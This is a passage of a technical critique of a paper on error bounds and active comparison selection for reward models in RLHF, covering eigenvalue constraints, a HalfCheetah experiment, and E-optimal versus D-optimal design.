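The entry-by-entry step loosens the bound here too, because it allows every entry of $\nabla\eta_i$ to be as large as $2b_1$, although the length of the whole vector is at most $2b_1$. With 84 parameters and $\delta=0.05$, the printed bound is about $74\,b_1/\sqrt n$. Applying the inequality of Hsu and colleagues to the ordinary Euclidean norm, which doesn't depend on the answers, gives about $3.2\,b_1/\sqrt n$.

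Putting Theorems 2 and 4 together at $\lambda=0$ gives, for large $n$, a limit on the policy's loss of about

$$\frac{2b_1^2}{\gamma\,\hat\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{8d\log(2d/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In this version, doubling $\hat\alpha$ lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the number of comparisons, whereas in the version at $\theta^*$ it has the same effect as doubling the number. With 84 parameters, bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 150 million comparisons, even with the largest possible $\hat\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

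The bound is only partly computable, although Chen and colleagues call it computable. A developer can calculate the eigenvalue $\hat\alpha$, which is the only part of the bound that the paper's two algorithms use. The constants $b_1$, $b_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are maxima over the whole ball and all trajectories, and $\gamma$ is a minimum over the whole ball. A developer would have to derive limits for them from the architecture, and such limits are usually very loose. The data also can't confirm that $\theta^*$ lies in the ball, or that training has found the global minimum.

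### Restricting the fit to well-covered parameters

Algorithm 2 works with a fixed dataset. It minimises the usual loss over the ball, but accepts only parameters at which the data matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\alpha_{\text{target}}$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\eta_i(\theta)\,\nabla\eta_i(\theta)^\top\;\succeq\;\alpha_{\text{target}}\,I.$$

The policy step afterwards is unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the target to half the eigenvalue at the current fit.

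The constraint doesn't follow from the theorem. A large eigenvalue $\hat\alpha$ tightens the bound when $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, but that is no reason to prefer parameters with a large eigenvalue. For a linear reward the matrix is the same at every $\theta$, so either every $\theta$ satisfies the constraint or none does. For a ReLU network no $\theta$ satisfies it, because a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the reward, which keeps the eigenvalue at zero.

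The constraint can also exclude the true parameter. In the one-parameter example, the matrix is just $(1+\theta/2)^2$. Suppose that $\theta^*=-0.5$ but the item wins two of the first three comparisons. The first fit is then 0.60, the matrix is 1.69, and setting the target at half that value rules out every $\theta$ below about −0.16. A single constrained fit therefore excludes $\theta^*$, but repeated fitting solves the problem here because recomputing the target at the next fit would readmit −0.5.

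The constraint also can't distinguish $\theta=0.5$ from $\theta=-0.9$ under the reward $\theta+2.5\theta^2$, which takes the same value at both. The slopes there are 3.5 and −3.5, so both parameters have the same eigenvalue.

Chen and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on the four-trajectory cubic reward from their earlier simulation, using 400 to 1,000 uniformly sampled comparisons. They report that it reduced the large errors of plain maximum likelihood. The error axis of their plot runs up to 4, but the Fisher information at $\theta^*$ implies that sampling noise should typically produce an error of only about 0.08 at 400 comparisons. Errors on the scale of the plot probably come from the optimiser stopping at the wrong parameter values, and the constraint may help by excluding such values.

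### Choosing comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue

In each round, Algorithm 3 holds $\hat\theta$ fixed and looks for the $m$ new pairs that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the enlarged data matrix. People compare those pairs, and the algorithm then refits the reward under the constraint of Algorithm 2.

In the example with $\alpha=0$, this solves the problem that pessimism could not. The best comparison to add is between the third and fourth trajectories, whose feature difference is $(0,0,-1)$. The fourth wins this comparison 73% of the time, so 50 repetitions would almost certainly show that it is better.

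Chen and colleagues build the enlarged matrix by averaging the old comparisons and the new batch separately and adding the two averages, so it is not quite the $\hat\Sigma$ of the theorem. With 100 old comparisons and 50 new ones, each new comparison counts twice as much as an old one.

An exact search for the best batch is infeasible because there are about $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 pairs from a pool of 10,000. Chen and colleagues suggest adding one pair at a time, choosing the pair that raises the eigenvalue most. For 84 parameters, this takes about half a million eigenvalue calculations on a small matrix, which an ordinary computer can manage. For larger models, they suggest iterative approximations such as LOBPCG, a standard algorithm for extreme eigenvalues, but they list finding an efficient approximation as an open problem.

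A more basic weakness of the one-at-a-time search is that the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero whichever pair is added next if two or more directions are still uncovered. The search then has no basis for choosing between pairs. This is always the case until the number of comparisons nearly reaches the number of parameters in the reward model.

Choosing pairs in this way also breaks the assumption of independent samples behind Chen and colleagues' theorem, because later pairs in Algorithm 3 depend on earlier answers. This is easy to repair for Theorem 2. Kazuoki Azuma's 1967 version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences implies that the theorem's entry-by-entry bounds still hold, with the same constants, if each pair is fixed before people answer it. The sharper noise bound in Theorem 1 would need different tools.

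### The HalfCheetah test

Chen and colleagues tried one round of Algorithm 3 on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. They generated 10,000 preferences from the simulator's default reward and trained a network with 84 parameters on 100 of them. They then added 50 more, chosen either at random or by Algorithm 3, and measured how well each reward model agreed with all 10,000.

| Training data | Accuracy on pairs | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
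|---|---|---|---|
| 100 initial | 73.39% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 100 initial + 50 random | 77.43% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 100 initial + 50 chosen | 96.43% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

They also trained policies on each reward with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chosen comparisons produced a policy closer to the one trained on the true reward than randomly added comparisons did.

The difference of 19 percentage points is large, but the paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. With 10,000 test pairs, sampling error in the accuracy is below half a point. Variation between training runs could be much larger, because whether a network this small gets stuck with a poor fit may depend on its starting point. Algorithm 3 changes the fitting as well as the data, so some of the gain may come from the constraint.

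The task is easy in that a good reward model mainly has to find one input among 40, the robot's forward speed, which makes up most of HalfCheetah's reward. The preferences come from a formula, so they lack the quirks and disagreements of human annotators. The experiment uses too few comparisons for the theorem to apply, so it tests only the rule for choosing pairs. It shows that the rule can work far better than random choice on a small problem, which would justify a larger test with several runs and competing methods.

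The second toy simulation supports the same conclusion. It uses the same four trajectories with the reward $\theta_1s+\theta_2t+\theta_1\theta_2st$, and has ten runs for each number of comparisons, from 10 to 60. Choosing the second half of the comparisons with Algorithm 3 gave lower parameter errors than sampling all of them uniformly.

### Maximising the determinant instead

In experimental design, a rule that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is called E-optimal. Most work on choosing comparisons for reward models instead uses D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the determinant is inversely related to the volume of the confidence region around the estimate. The paper uses D-optimal design to choose both the conversations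 and the people who judge them.

The two rules can pick different comparisons. Suppose the information matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and the next comparison can add either 1 to the first entry or 6 to the second. The first option raises the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 2 and the determinant from 4 to 8. The second leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 1 but raises the determinant to 10. The E-optimal rule picks the first option because it improves the weakest direction, as Theorem 3 requires, while the D-optimal rule picks the second because a large enough gain in other directions can outweigh a weak one.

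The determinant has a practical advantage for neural networks because their weights have no natural units. Changing the units of one parameter multiplies every determinant by the same factor, so the ranking of pairs stays the same. The same change can reverse an E-optimal choice. If the first entry above and what a comparison adds to it were both 100 times larger, the second option would raise the smallest eigenvalue and the first would not.

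Greedy D-optimal selection also takes less computation. Adding a pair with gradient difference $x$ to a matrix $A$ multiplies its determinant by $1+x^\top A^{-1}x$, so the greedy choice is the pair with the largest $x^\top A^{-1}x$. If $A=\Sigma+\lambda I$, this is the rule Zhu and colleagues suggest for active learning, which is to compare the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past data. A positive $\lambda$ keeps the determinant above zero, so the rule can rank pairs even when the data leave many directions uncovered.

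*Reviving The Classics* (2025), by Shen, Sun and Ton, applies D-optimal design to the last layer of a reward model. It uses the Fisher information, which weights each pair by the logistic slope $\sigma'(\eta)$, and adds a multiple of the identity for the reason just given. Algorithm 3 omits the slope and so overvalues pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. For example, if the reward is linear and a pair has reward difference 3, doubling the feature difference quadruples the pair's contribution to $\Sigma$. But the reward difference rises to 6, the outcome becomes almost certain, and the pair's Fisher information falls to about a fifth of what it was. *Dual Active Learning* also criticizes earlier D-optimal methods for leaving out the slope.

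Other rules skip comparisons whose outcome is already clear, because more data on them would add little to deciding which answer is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) includes one such rule among its baselines. The rule goes through the candidate pairs in random order and selects a pair for labeling only when the lower confidence limit on the reward difference is below a threshold such as 0.1.

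Exploration methods from the bandit literature concentrate comparisons on options that might be the best. One version of Verma and colleagues' neural dueling bandits compares the option with the highest estimated reward to the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Algorithm 3 instead chooses comparisons that cover the least covered direction, even if that direction affects only answers that a good policy would never give. This wastes comparisons if the goal is one good policy, but it is useful if the same reward model will later score many different policies.

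Guarantees for these methods mostly assume a reward that is linear in its parameters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* freezes the language model and trains only a linear layer on top, because the bounds on the number of comparisons would not hold if the features changed during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that methods based on optimal design often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Algorithm 3 also relies on one, since it computes every gradient at the current fit, and a poor first fit can lead it to choose the wrong pairs. Zhu and colleagues left open how to build valid confidence sets when the features change slowly during training. Theorem 2 answers this only where its small-ball and coverage conditions hold.
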